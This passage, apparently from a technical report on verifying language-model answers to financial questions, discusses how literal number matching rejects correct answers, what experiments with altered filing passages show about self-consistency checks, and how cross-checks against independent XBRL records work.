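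A check that matches numbers too literally can also reject correct answers. Xiong and colleagues found that their checking program treated "$394.3 billion" and "$394,300 million" as different amounts and triggered needless retries. Removing the program raised the share of accepted answers from 31% to 32%, which could be chance. In the same system, a judge without reference answers sent back 33 of 150 answers, and retrying corrected 12 of them.

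### Checking against a source the model didn't read

All of these checks are weaker if they use the same evidence as the model. *FinVeriQA* reports an experiment on 60 questions about company filings, in which the researchers changed the relevant figure in each passage by 18% or 27%. Mistral 7B answered each question five times. Its most common answer was never right, but its five answers agreed with each other about as often as when the passages were correct.

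Comparing the answers with the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, and comparing them with the original passage caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 40 questions, the shares were 68% and 90%. These rates are rough, because even with correct passages Mistral's most common answer was right only half the time. They are also a best case, since the second comparison used a source known to be correct.

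A company could use a separately retrieved XBRL record as the second source. The extra request takes time, and *FinVeriQA*'s system took 1.1 seconds to fetch one section of a filing. The record must also be independent of the first source. If a vendor copied the false $4.62bn into the record from the same misprinted page, the two sources would agree on the wrong figure.

Even with the original passage, the check missed 23% of Mistral's errors. It accepted any answer whose number appeared in that passage, so the missed errors were probably other figures from the same passage. Catching these errors requires comparing the company, measure, period and unit as well as the digits.
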